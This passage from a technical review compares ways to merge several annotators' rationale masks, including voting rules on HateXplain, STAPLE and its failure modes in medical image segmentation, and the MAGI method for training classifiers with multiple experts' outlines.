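|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.697 | 0.692 | 0.448 | 0.664 | 0.494 | 0.096 |
| Intersection | 0.685 | 0.679 | 0.531 | 0.820 | 0.554 | 0.051 |
| Majority vote | 0.684 | 0.677 | 0.562 | 0.859 | 0.558 | 0.072 |
| Union | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.873 | 0.573 | 0.054 |
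| SampleOneAgg | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.569 | 0.872 | 0.526 | 0.040 |

Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the three labels. Averaging gave the best accuracy and the least plausible explanations, while the union gave the worst accuracy and the highest AUPRC. SampleOneAgg came close to the best on both measures. Tsukamoto and Li interpret this as a trade-off between performance and explainability, and suggest that the union's extra words are noise for the classifier.

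They trained each model only once, however, so some of the differences may be luck. Eilertsen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. They trained BERT on HateXplain with five random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.007 for accuracy, 0.010 for macro F1 and 0.001 for AUPRC. Their training method was different, but if the variation is similar here, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 0.01 in accuracy. The intersection and the union differ by 0.009, or 17 test posts, which could easily be luck. Averaging beat the union by 0.021, which is less likely to be luck. The AUPRC differences between the intersection and the other voting rules are far larger than the variation between seeds.

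The union's high plausibility may be partly due to the scoring. Tsukamoto and Li compared the model's explanations with the three annotators' separate masks, so a model could get credit for a word that only one person had marked. Training on the union teaches a model to find such words. Scoring against the majority mask would probably favour the union less.

Averaging had an AUPRC of only 0.664, compared with 0.872 for SampleOneAgg, which is puzzling because the two methods use almost the same target. With three annotators, SampleOneAgg marks a word with one vote a third of the time, because the word is in the union but not in the other two masks. It marks a word with two votes two thirds of the time, because the word is in the union and the majority mask, and it always marks a word with three votes. These rates are the same as the values in the averaged mask, although the match is no longer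 exact if the developer rescales each mask before training.

Earlier results are just as inconsistent. Mathew and colleagues reported an AUPRC of 0.626 for BERT trained on averaged masks, worse than the 0.778 they got without rationale training. Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu also trained BERT on averaged masks in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) and got 0.868, about the same as Tsukamoto and Li's union. Implementation details, such as how sharply the target concentrates on the marked words, probably matter more here than the decision to average.

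### Does the union or the intersection work better?

Mehra and colleagues were the first to compare the union and the intersection on HateXplain. They expected the intersection to help classification because words that everyone marks should be the most closely tied to the label. Accuracy was 0.700 with the intersection, 0.689 with averaging and 0.680 with the union. The union again gave the more plausible explanations, with an AUPRC of 0.858 against 0.819. When they reduced the weight on the rationale loss from 100 to 1, the intersection's accuracy lead over the union shrank from 0.020 to 0.010.

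Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, seem to contradict this. They trained BERT and three other small language models on HateXplain with either union or intersection masks, using three random seeds for each combination. They then divided each model's F1 with rationale training by its F1 without it. Union masks gave the higher ratio for three of the four models and tied with intersection masks on the fourth. They conclude that including words the annotators disagree about helps the model, at least for hate speech.

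The ratios are misleading, though, because their denominators differ. Each denominator is the F1 of a model trained without rationales. That model is trained on the same posts and labels regardless of the mask, so its F1 should be the same in both comparisons, but it varied a good deal, presumably because of random seeds or training settings. Multiplying each ratio by its denominator gives the F1 of the model trained with rationales.

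| Model | Union: baseline F1 × ratio | F1 with union masks | Intersection: baseline F1 × ratio | F1 with intersection masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.660 × 1.01 | 0.667 | 0.673 × 0.99 | 0.666 |
| Pythia | 0.582 × 1.07 | 0.623 | 0.621 × 1.03 | 0.640 |
| ModernBERT | 0.499 × 1.22 | 0.609 | 0.547 × 1.14 | 0.624 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.542 × 1.02 | 0.553 | 0.541 × 1.02 | 0.552 |

The union no longer has an advantage. BERT and GPT-Neo did equally well with both masks, and Pythia and ModernBERT did slightly better with the intersection. Kamp and colleagues' confidence intervals for the ratios also overlap for every model.

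Their other two arguments for the union have a similar weakness. They found better (lower) sufficiency for union masks than for intersection masks, but the union contains every word in the intersection and usually more, so a model reading only the marked words saw more of the post. They also trained models to predict which words were in the mask, and divided each model's score by the score of a baseline that gave every word the more common value. For BERT, the ratio was 1.15 with the union and 1.04 with the intersection. Most words are outside the intersection, so its baseline already scored 0.863 and the ratio could not have exceeded 1.16. The union's baseline scored 0.648, which left much more room for improvement.

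Read this way, the three studies largely agree. For BERT, the intersection beat the union in F1 by 0.021 in Mehra and colleagues' runs and by 0.009 in Tsukamoto and Li's, and had no lead in Kamp and colleagues'. The union may lower accuracy slightly, but the effect is too small to settle with so few runs. Its advantage in plausibility is clearer, since both studies that measured AUPRC found a gap of 0.04 to 0.05. The evidence all comes from one dataset and fairly small models, and each post had at most three rationales. With ten annotators, the union and intersection would differ much more, and their results might too.

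### Masks that no annotator drew

Voting decides each word or pixel separately, so it can produce a merged mask that nobody would accept as a whole. Suppose three radiologists examine a row of ten pixels, and each sees a single lesion.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
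| Radiologist 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The majority mask shows two small lesions with healthy tissue between them. The union shows one lesion ten pixels long, though no annotator thought it was longer than six. The intersection shows no lesion.

Medical imaging researchers have long known that voting leaves holes and islands. One remedy, shape-based averaging, measures each pixel's distance from the edge of each outline, counting distances inside the outline as negative. It keeps the pixels whose average distance is below zero. Pixel 5 is 0.5 outside the first outline, 2.5 inside the second and 1.5 outside the third, so its average is −0.17 and it stays. The method keeps only pixels 5 and 6. They form a single lesion, as everyone expected, but only radiologist 2 had marked either pixel.

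Rough markings also cause problems for voting. Liang and colleagues asked annotators to click on the flawed parts of an image, then drew a disk around each click with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. If two people click on the same deformed hand but one radius apart, only 39% of each disk overlaps the other. A vote that required both people to agree would keep only this overlap and drop the rest of the hand. Liang and colleagues averaged the disks instead, although they used majority vote for words.

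The same thing happens in text. In the example where annotator 1 marks only word 1, the majority mask consists of words 1 and 3. Nobody chose that pair, and annotators 1 and 3 had no word in common. Voting can also discard a reason that everyone shares. Suppose a comment calls a group lazy, stupid and filthy, and the instructions ask for just enough words to justify the label. If three annotators each mark a different insult, the majority mask is empty even though all three objected to the insults. When annotators give different reasons, the majority can instead keep fragments of several arguments that don't amount to a reason.

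Voting on characters can split words. *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) examined the toxic comments described above and found that about 90% of the marked passages began and ended at word boundaries. The rest included stray single letters and a "You" in which only "ou" was marked. Either careless highlighting or voting could have caused these errors. For example, if one annotator selects "idio", another selects "diot" and a third selects none of the word, the majority vote marks "dio". The HLE-UPC team removed isolated letters and extended longer fragments to whole words, which worked better than deleting partly marked words. Voting on whole words avoids the problem.

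A developer who wants a mask that somebody endorsed can choose one of the originals, such as the one that overlaps most with the others. For the row of pixels, this is radiologist 2's outline, which has an IoU of 0.25 with each of the other two, while those two don't overlap. Radiologist 2's outline is a coherent reading of the image, but it includes two pixels that neither of the other radiologists marked.

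## Estimating a true mask and each expert's reliability

Voting gives a careless expert as much weight as a careful one. We could estimate the correct outline better if we knew how reliable each expert is, and we could measure their reliability if we knew the outline, but usually we know neither. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both together. They studied errors in patient records and estimated individual error rates without knowing the patient's true answer. Their procedure, expectation-maximization (EM), which they called "slow but sure", alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the error rates.

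Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, applied the idea to medical images. They wanted to score outlining software on clinical scans, but nobody has a true outline of a living patient's organ to compare against. STAPLE takes several masks of the same image and returns the probability that each pixel belongs to the structure, and an estimate of each mask author's reliability. Hamzaoui, Montagne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)*, still describe STAPLE as the go-to method, though they show it has serious flaws.

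### How STAPLE works

The model assumes that one true mask exists and that each expert k has two fixed characteristics:

- Sensitivity pₖ is the probability that the expert marks a pixel that is truly part of the structure.
- Specificity qₖ is the probability that the expert leaves a pixel unmarked when it is truly background.

The model also includes a prior w, the probability that a pixel belongs to the structure before anyone looks at the masks. Common choices are 1/2 and the average fraction of the image that the experts marked. The model assumes that experts make errors independently of one another.

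If expert k marks a pixel, the odds that it belongs to the structure are multiplied by pₖ/(1 − qₖ). If the expert leaves it unmarked, the multiplier is (1 − pₖ)/qₖ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote:

log-odds = ln(w/(1 − w)) + Σ over experts who marked it: ln(pₖ/(1 − qₖ)) + Σ over experts who did not: ln((1 − pₖ)/qₖ)

EM uses this formula as follows.

1. Choose starting values, such as 0.99 for every sensitivity and specificity. Some implementations start from the majority mask instead.
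2. Expectation step: apply the formula to every pixel and convert the log-odds into a probability u.
3. Maximization step: update each expert's reliability, treating the probabilities as fractions of pixels. The new pₖ is the sum of u over the pixels that expert k marked, divided by the sum of u over all pixels. The new qₖ is the sum of 1 − u over the pixels that expert k left unmarked, divided by the sum of 1 − u over all pixels.
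4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing, then keep the pixels whose probability exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.5.

In an invented image of 20 pixels, each pixel has a prior of 0.2, which gives starting odds of 0.25. Experts 1 and 2 have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, so a mark from either multiplies the odds by 18 and a missing mark multiplies them by 0.105. Expert 3 has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8, so a mark multiplies the odds by only 3 and a missing mark multiplies them by 0.5.

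| Marked by | Number of pixels | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 | 0.25 × 0.105 × 0.105 × 0.5 = 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expert 3 only | 2 | 0.25 × 0.105 × 0.105 × 3 = 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Expert 1 only | 1 | 0.25 × 18 × 0.105 × 0.5 = 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Experts 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.25 × 18 × 0.105 × 3 = 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Experts 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.25 × 18 × 18 × 0.5 = 40.5 | 0.98 |
| All three | 2 | 0.25 × 18 × 18 × 3 = 243 | 0.996 |

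The probabilities add up to 3.78 pixels. Expert 3 marked 2.60 of those, so expert 3's sensitivity rises from 0.60 to 2.60/3.78 = 0.69. The same calculation for the background raises expert 3's specificity from 0.80 to 0.85. Expert 2's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.78 because expert 2 left out the pixel that experts 1 and 3 both marked. In the next round, with the prior held at 0.2, that pixel's probability rises from 0.59 to 0.76 because expert 2's omission now has less weight.

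A cut-off of 0.5 gives the same mask as majority vote here, even though expert 3 is much less reliable than the others. Overruling a majority takes a larger difference in reliability. If an expert with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 marks a pixel, and two experts like expert 3 don't, the odds that the pixel is in the true mask are 0.25 × 95 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.9. That is a probability of 0.86, so STAPLE would keep a pixel that majority vote would drop.

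The estimated mask also depends on the cut-off. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* uses 0.95, the default in its software. In the example, this cut-off would drop the pixel that experts 1 and 3 marked and keep the one that experts 1 and 2 marked.

Multiplying the experts' evidence is only right if their errors are independent. Suppose experts 1 and 2 trained together and always draw the same outline. Their two marks are then a single piece of evidence, so the pixel they both marked should have odds of 0.25 × 18 × 0.5 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69 rather than 0.98. Difficult items cause the same problem. The blurred edge of a lesion on a scan is hard for everyone, so experts are likely to make the same mistakes there, and STAPLE's probabilities will be too close to 0 or 1. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with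 Difficulty*, add item difficulty to Dawid and Skene's model, which leaves it out.

STAPLE also doesn't use the scan itself. The original paper included a way to make neighbouring pixels agree, but Hamzaoui and colleagues note that the most widely used implementations omit it. The merged mask can therefore have the same holes and islands as a majority mask.

### Why reliability often stops mattering

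In 2014, Van Leemput and Sabuncu, in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth*, showed that STAPLE often does no more than count votes. The reason can be seen in the log-odds formula. Let A be the average weight of a mark, ln(p/(1 − q)), and let B be the average weight of a missing mark with its sign reversed, so that both are positive. Let C be the weight of the prior against the structure, ln((1 − w)/w). If a fraction f of n experts mark a pixel, its log-odds are roughly

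n × f × A − n × (1 − f) × B − C

This is positive when

f > (B + C/n) / (A + B)

The right-hand side is the same for every pixel, so STAPLE keeps exactly those pixels that a large enough share of experts marked, regardless of which experts marked them.

The approximation holds when there are many experts, because individual differences in weight average out. It also holds when the image includes a large area that every expert left unmarked. This area counts toward every expert's specificity, so the experts' weights become similar even if their markings around the lesion differ considerably.

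The threshold is usually below one half because, with a large background, specificity is close to 1, which makes A large and has almost no effect on B. If every expert has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999, A is 6.8 and B is 2.3. With a prior of 0.02, the threshold is then 0.34 for 5 experts and 0.26 for 37. It falls as experts are added because the prior counts for less relative to the votes. If sensitivity and specificity were equal and the prior were 1/2, A would equal B and the rule would be majority vote.

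Van Leemput and Sabuncu tested this on brain scans. Their "raters" were hand-drawn outlines of ten brain structures from other people's scans, warped by software to fit each new brain, rather than people outlining the same scan. This is a common way to outline structures automatically. For each STAPLE mask, they found the vote threshold that reproduced it best and measured the overlap. The basic version of STAPLE uses every pixel, the restricted version leaves out pixels on which all raters agree, and the advanced version also assumes that raters tend to do better than chance and estimates the prior from the data.

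| Raters | Basic: threshold (Dice) | Restricted: threshold (Dice) | Advanced: threshold (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 (1.00) | 0.41 (0.89) | 0.45 (0.91) |
| 15 | 0.17 (0.99) | 0.46 (0.98) | 0.46 (0.98) |
| 37 | 0.14 (1.00) | 0.44 (0.99) | 0.43 (0.99) |

The basic version included a pixel if at least 2 of 5 raters, 3 of 15, or 6 of 37 had marked it. These thresholds depend on how much background there is and how many raters took part. They don't take into account whether misses are worse than false marks, which would be a reason to set a low threshold.

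Leaving out the agreed pixels brings the threshold close to majority vote. With 15 or more raters, the result is still nearly identical to thresholding. With five, the overlap drops to about 0.9, so it matters which raters marked a pixel, but the estimates are much less trustworthy. EM improves its solution at each round and can get stuck at a local optimum, where small changes worsen the fit even though a better solution exists elsewhere. In the restricted version with five raters, STAPLE missed the best solution in 55% of cases.

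The best-fitting solution was also sometimes wrong. If the prior is close to 1/2, a solution that swaps structure and background and treats every rater as worse than chance fits the data almost as well as the correct one. With 15 and 37 raters, the swapped solution fitted best in more than 20% of cases, and STAPLE avoided it only because it stopped at a local optimum.

The advanced version rules out the swap. With five raters, restarting it from a grid of 100 initial values found a better solution in 23% of cases, but with 15 or 37 raters the first attempt was always good enough. Van Leemput and Sabuncu also searched directly for the most probable mask, averaging over all possible reliabilities. With five raters, this produced masks that were, on average, over 100,000 times more probable than STAPLE's under the same model. STAPLE estimates a single set of reliabilities and ignores the uncertainty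 in that estimate, which is risky when many other sets fit the data almost as well.

### Cropping the image changes the answer

Hamzaoui and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of STAPLE, adding background pushes the merged mask towards the union of the experts' masks. This version has no prior and decides each pixel outright instead of giving it a probability. Suppose three experts each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and wrongly mark 10 background pixels. In a tightly cropped image with 1,000 background pixels, their specificity is 0.99. A pixel marked by only one expert has log-odds of 4.50 − 2.29 − 2.29 = −0.08, so STAPLE leaves it out. If the experts mark the same pixels in an image with 100,000 background pixels, their specificity is 0.9999 and the log-odds are 9.11 − 2.30 − 2.30 = 4.51, so STAPLE includes the pixel.

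A prior equal to the average fraction of the image that the experts marked shrinks as the background grows, which cancels the extra weight of one mark. A second mark still gains weight, so any pixel with two marks ends up in the mask if the image is large enough, no matter how many experts left it out.

Hamzaoui and colleagues merged real outlines of four structures to see how much this matters in practice. The table shows how much larger the merged masks were, on average, than a majority mask. For standard STAPLE, they thresholded the probabilities at 0.5.

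| Structure | Experts | Simplified STAPLE | Standard STAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole spinal cord | 4 | +11% | +6% |
| Inner part of the prostate | 5 | +22% | +11% |
| Grey matter of the spinal cord | 4 | +47% | +19% |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions | 7 | +151% | +68% |

The effect was largest for the multiple sclerosis lesions, which are small and which the experts outlined very differently. Nobody knows the true outlines, so the larger masks aren't necessarily worse. But a developer who merged experts' masks of such lesions could get a much larger training target just by choosing STAPLE over voting. Hamzaoui and colleagues advise researchers to state the size of the image area they used, or to repeat the calculation with several sizes. Their own method finds a mask with a small average distance from the experts' masks, using distances based on IoU or Dice. Neither measure counts pixels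 that both masks leave out, so the amount of background doesn't affect the result. The method's lesion masks were 16 to 19% larger than the majority masks.

### Does majority vote beat STAPLE?

Simulated images have a known true mask, so they can show which method is more accurate. Renjie He (2026), in *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?*, drew an ellipse on a small square image and generated imperfect masks by shifting the boundary and flipping pixels at random. With seven or more simulated raters, STAPLE's mask was nearly the same as the average of the raters' masks thresholded at about 0.30 to 0.35. With three raters, the match was exact at a threshold of 0.17. A pixel marked by one of the three raters exceeds that threshold, so STAPLE returned the union of their masks.

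These raters all had a sensitivity between 0.75 and 0.95. They were fairly similar, so there was little to gain from telling them apart. The experiment also doesn't test how STAPLE handles a group that includes a very poor rater.

The most damaging result concerns small objects. In this test, He used five raters and varied the object's size. The last column, calculated from the Dice scores, shows how many background pixels STAPLE must have included if its mask covered the whole object.

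| Object's share of the image | Majority vote (Dice) | STAPLE (Dice) | Implied extra pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.1% | 0.932 | 0.911 | 900 |
| 19.6% | 0.919 | 0.864 | 1,000 |
| 9.3% | 0.885 | 0.431 | 4,000 |
| 4.9% | 0.841 | 0.281 | 4,100 |
| 1.9% | 0.746 | 0.143 | 3,800 |
| 0.9% | 0.610 | 0.080 | 3,500 |
| 0.5% | 0.556 | 0.046 | 3,300 |

In this collapse, STAPLE probably marked far too much of the image as object, as it did with three raters. For every object below 10% of the image, the Dice scores fit a mask with a similar number of extra pixels, between 20% and 27% of the background. If five raters each wrongly marked 5 or 6% of the background at random, their combined errors would cover about that much. The paper instead describes a feedback loop in which STAPLE finds less and less of the object until the whole image is background, but an empty mask would have a Dice score of 0.

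EM can get stuck on the union of the experts' masks because, once the union is the current estimate of the truth, no expert has marked anything outside it. Every expert then has an estimated specificity of 1, and a single mark is enough to keep a pixel in the next round. Accurate reliabilities would prevent this. For five experts with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, a pixel marked by only one of them should have a probability below 0.001 of belonging to the object when the object fills 5% of the image. The failure therefore seems to come from estimating the reliabilities rather than from the formula that uses them.

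The simulation also makes majority vote look better than it would on real scans. Random stray pixels almost never coincide, so a majority of five raters would keep only about 20 or 30 of them. But radiologists draw closed outlines and tend to disagree at the edges, often in the same places. STAPLE's 0.28 against majority vote's 0.84 at 4.9% is good evidence that STAPLE can fail badly on small objects, but little evidence of how large the difference would be for human experts.

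In simulations, 95% of STAPLE runs ended in a local optimum. Each simulated dataset had 20 runs, and a run was counted as ending in a local optimum if its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, was more than 1 below the best of the 20. The best run can't meet this criterion, so 95% means that the other 19 runs met it on every dataset.

However, the runs used different priors, ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. If the prior stayed fixed during each run, as in the original STAPLE, the runs were fitting different models, and their fit would differ even if each had found its own best solution. The ellipse fills about 17% of the image. Compared with a prior that matches this share, a prior of 0.20 would lower the log-likelihood of the same mask by about 50, and a prior of 0.9 would lower it by over 20,000. The average gap between the best and worst runs was between 4,000 and 18,000, so the choice of prior could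 account for it. Differences in fit are evidence of local optima only if all runs fit the same model from different starting points, as they did for Van Leemput and Sabuncu's 23% figure.

The experiment shows that STAPLE is sensitive to the prior when there are few experts. The Dice scores of the 20 runs differed by as much as 0.54 on average with three or five experts, but by 0.03 with ten.

In a further experiment, a neural network received the image and five masks, and learned a reliability weight for each annotator. It reached a Dice score of 0.999, compared with 0.836 for majority vote and 0.817 for STAPLE. But the network trained on the true masks, which no real project has, and the image alone was enough to find the object. The object had a brightness of 0.7 and the background 0, with random noise of 0.08, so marking every pixel brighter than 0.35 would misclassify about six pixels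 in a million without using the annotators' masks.

The network gave its lowest weight, 0.463, to a rater who marked at random in a fifth of the images. The weights of the four ordinary raters ranged from 0.551 to 0.675, a wider spread than the gap between the random rater and the lowest of them. Researchers need to test whether a classifier can usefully learn annotator weights on images where the answer is harder to see.

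He recommends majority vote as the default for up to ten experts, particularly for small structures. This is reasonable advice, mainly because the work on real images supports it. The evidence in STAPLE's favour is harder to interpret. *Enhancing auto-segmentation accuracy and robustness through multiple deep learning systems* found that merging the outlines of several automatic systems with STAPLE usually matched or outperformed the better systems. That is a good reason to merge outlines, but voting might have done just as well. *Quantification of LV function and mass by cardiovascular magnetic resonance* (Suinesiaputra, Bluemke and colleagues, 2015), a study of heart scans, shows one image near the tip of the heart, chosen to illustrate the difference, where STAPLE found an acceptable contour and voting didn't.

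### Spatial STAPLE and SIMPLE

An expert may be good at one part of an image and poor at another. *Formulating Spatially Varying Performance in the Statistical Fusion Framework* (Asman and Landman, 2012) therefore lets each expert's reliability vary smoothly across the image. Its method, Spatial STAPLE, performs the maximization step separately in a small window around each pixel. When a window contains too few marks for a good estimate, the method pulls the local estimate towards the expert's average for the whole image.

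Spatial STAPLE has had mixed results against STAPLE. In *Bayesian Parameter Estimation and Segmentation in the Multi-Atlas Random Orbit Model*, it had higher Dice scores on 11 of 16 brain structures, including the left amygdala (0.745 against 0.662), and lower scores on the other five, including both halves of the thalamus. In one of He's simulations, three raters were good on the left half of the image and three on the right. This should have suited Spatial STAPLE, but it scored 0.442, below STAPLE at 0.504 and majority vote at 0.789. The likely cause is the pull towards the average, which is wrong for both halves.

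SIMPLE, from *Label fusion in atlas-based segmentation using a selective and iterative method* (Langerak, van der Heide and colleagues, 2010), scores each mask by its overlap with a consensus instead of using sensitivity and specificity. As *BraTS Toolkit* describes it, SIMPLE takes a majority vote, measures each mask's Dice overlap with the result, and votes again using the overlaps as weights. It discards masks that fall below a minimum overlap, then repeats the process with the rest. *BraTS Toolkit* includes an implementation for brain tumours.

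Langerak and colleagues found SIMPLE significantly better than STAPLE on prostate scans from 100 patients. The masks came from software that fitted existing outlines to each new scan, and a fit can fail completely. Discarding failures makes good sense there. The same rule would remove a radiologist who has a different but defensible view of where the tumour ends. (The method called SIMPLE in He's paper is a variant that weights raters separately at each pixel, so its scores don't apply to the original.)

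### Highlighted words and minority views

None of these studies used highlighted words, so applying their results to text is an inference. Unmarked words correspond to background. HateXplain annotators marked about a quarter of the words in an average post, well above the level at which STAPLE failed in the simulation. Highlights in a long document may be much sparser. If annotators mark one sentence in a long review, the rest is agreed background, and STAPLE is likely to treat it as it does the healthy tissue around a small lesion. Every annotator's specificity would be close to 1, and words that only a few annotators marked would enter the merged rationale. Adding normal posts with every word treated as unmarked would have the same effect, although these posts contain no information about the disputed words. Leaving out words that nobody marked, as the restricted version does, should reduce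 the problem.

Short texts raise a different difficulty. For example, suppose we apply the simplified version of STAPLE to the 16-word post about immigration, starting from the majority mask, which is the same as annotator 1's.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Annotator 2 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Annotator 3 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

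Annotator 1 now seems infallible, so the others can't change the result and the procedure stops. If the procedure starts from the union, every specificity is 1 and it stops at the union. It would also stop at the intersection, or at the mask of annotator 2 or 3, if it started there. Sixteen words are too few to estimate six reliability figures, so a developer would have to pool each annotator's marks over many posts.

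Pooling gives steadier estimates, but it doesn't change what they measure. Annotator 2 has the lowest specificity because of three words that nobody else marked: "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". STAPLE can't determine whether those marks are mistakes, because it compares each annotator with an estimate built from everyone's marks. A low score therefore shows only that an annotator disagrees with the others.

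Suinesiaputra and colleagues' study shows how this can happen with experts. Seven experienced heart-imaging laboratories outlined the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 15 people, and the researchers merged the contours with STAPLE. Each laboratory was consistent with itself. For the volume of the filled chamber, the standard deviation of a laboratory's differences from the consensus was between 5 and 12 ml, but the average difference ranged from 37 ml below the consensus for one laboratory to 41 ml above it for another. The researchers traced this to the laboratories' contouring protocols, some of which place the boundary further in than others. STAPLE would give a laboratory with small contours a low sensitivity and one with large contours a low specificity, although both were following their own protocols carefully.

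More data of the same kind would not reveal which protocol is correct. Xing, Prince and Landman (2016) showed this in *Investigation of Bias in Continuous Medical Image Label Fusion* for a version of STAPLE in which raters give numbers instead of yes-or-no marks. The model describes each rater by a bias and a variance, but the biases cannot be determined from the ratings. If every true value were 5 units higher and every rater's bias 5 units lower, the ratings would be the same. Suinesiaputra and colleagues recommend agreeing on a protocol before experts start drawing, or correcting for each laboratory's bias afterwards.

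Text annotators can also differ in what they know. For example, a moderator may recognise a harmless-looking word as a coded slur and mark it in many posts, while colleagues who don't know the code leave it unmarked. STAPLE would treat each of these marks as a probable error and lower its estimate of the moderator's specificity, which would also reduce the weight given to the moderator's marks on other words.

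## Guiding an image classifier with several experts' markings

In the previous section, the merged outline was the end result. Experts' outlines can also serve as rationales for training a classifier. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *MAGI*, designed a method for doing this when the experts disagree. It addresses three problems:

- Noisy markings: experts vary in experience and attention to detail, and some draw larger outlines than others.
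- Unknown authorship: datasets often don't record who drew which outline, partly for privacy reasons, so a developer can't estimate each person's reliability across images.
- Missing markings: not every expert marks every image.

Their main dataset, LIDC-IDRI, is a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from 1,010 patients. *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules* describes how four radiologists first marked each scan independently, then reviewed their own marks alongside the anonymised marks of the other three, and outlined every nodule they judged to be at least 3 mm across. *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images* notes that they weren't required to agree. As a result, each nodule has between one and four annotations, according to *Use of fractals in determining the malignancy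 degree of lung nodules*. The second reading probably removed many slips, so the remaining disagreements are more likely to be considered judgments. But because the radiologists saw each other's marks, the final outlines aren't independent, although STAPLE assumes they are.

### How MAGI works

MAGI trains the classifier together with a generator, a second network that imitates the annotators.

1. Each annotator gets a latent vector, a list of numbers that starts out random. Training adjusts it to capture how that annotator tends to mark.
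2. The available masks for an image are merged into a 50% consensus, which stands in for the unknown true mask. One network encodes the image and another encodes the consensus.
3. The generator combines both encodings with each annotator's vector and draws the mask that this annotator would be expected to produce. It does so for every annotator, including those who never marked the image.
4. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two sets at the lowest total cost, matches the real masks to the generated ones. The cost of a pair is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels.
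5. The classifier's explanation is compared with all the generated masks, using a learned weight for each annotator.

Suppose that two people marked an image, with masks of 90 and 110 pixels, and that the generator has three annotator vectors and draws masks of 100, 130 and 170 pixels. If the masks are nested, two masks differ by the difference in their sizes. Both real masks are closest to the 100-pixel one, but a generated mask can have only one partner. Pairing 90 with 100 and 110 with 130 gives a total difference of 30, the lowest possible. The 170-pixel mask has no partner and fills in for the missing annotator. (The constraints printed in the paper require every generated mask to have a partner, which is impossible when markings are missing.)

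This matching treats each image separately, so it can create marking styles that no person has. Suppose annotator A draws 90 pixels on this image and 110 on the next, while B does the reverse. Both times, the matching assigns the smaller mask to the first vector and the larger one to the second. The generator learns one style that marks fewer pixels and one that marks more, although A and B mark the same amount on average. Zhang and colleagues report that one of their vectors consistently produces small masks and another large ones, which they interpret as conservative and aggressive personalities, but sorting each image's masks by size would produce the same pattern.

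The classifier is ResNet18, a fairly small image network, and its explanation is a Grad-CAM heatmap. Grad-CAM takes the coarse feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer, weights each by how strongly it affects the score for a class, and adds them up, keeping only positive values. If Mᵤ is the generated mask for annotator u, H is the heatmap and wᵤ is the annotator's weight, the loss for one image is

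explanation loss = Σ wᵤ × |Mᵤ − H|, where the weights sum to 1

total loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × explanation loss + 0.1 × generation loss

The bars mean the sum of absolute differences over all pixels. The generation loss is the total difference between the matched real and generated masks. Training adjusts the classifier, the generator, the annotator vectors and the weights together.

### Results on lung and pancreas scans

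Zhang and colleagues trained on only 100 lung images, half of them showing a nodule, and tested on 2,400. To detect pancreatic tumours, they trained on 40 scans. They compared MAGI with three simpler ways of using several masks: the consensus, the mean of the losses against each mask, and one mask chosen at random. The table also includes RES-G, an earlier method that smooths the marked area with a fixed Gaussian filter. AUC is the percentage chance that the classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

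| Method | Lung accuracy | Lung AUC | Pancreas accuracy | Pancreas AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No markings | 66.4 | 71.8 | 85.1 | 96.1 |
| Consensus | 67.4 | 72.3 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Mean loss | 67.1 | 72.4 | 88.9 | 96.4 |
| Random annotator | 66.8 | 72.2 | 86.4 | 96.9 |
| RES-G | 68.6 | 74.7 | 89.9 | 96.7 |
| MAGI | 69.0 | 74.2 | 90.0 | 96.9 |

The three simple methods have similar lung scores, which makes sense if they all use absolute differences. For a pixel that one of three annotators marked, the differences add up to a + (1 − a) + a = 1 + a, where a is the heatmap's value. This sum is lowest at a = 0, which matches the two annotators who left the pixel unmarked. (The squared differences used earlier for text are lowest at the average, 1/3.) Choosing a random annotator gives the same loss on average, so all three methods push the heatmap towards the majority mask.

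MAGI beat the consensus on lung scans by 1.6 points, or about 37 test images. The paper gives no error bars, and with 100 training images, a different sample or random seed could easily change the result. RES-G came within 0.4 points of MAGI and had a higher AUC, so smoothing the mask worked about as well as modelling the annotators. Zhang and colleagues also don't test the generator, the matching and the weights separately, so we can't tell which helped.

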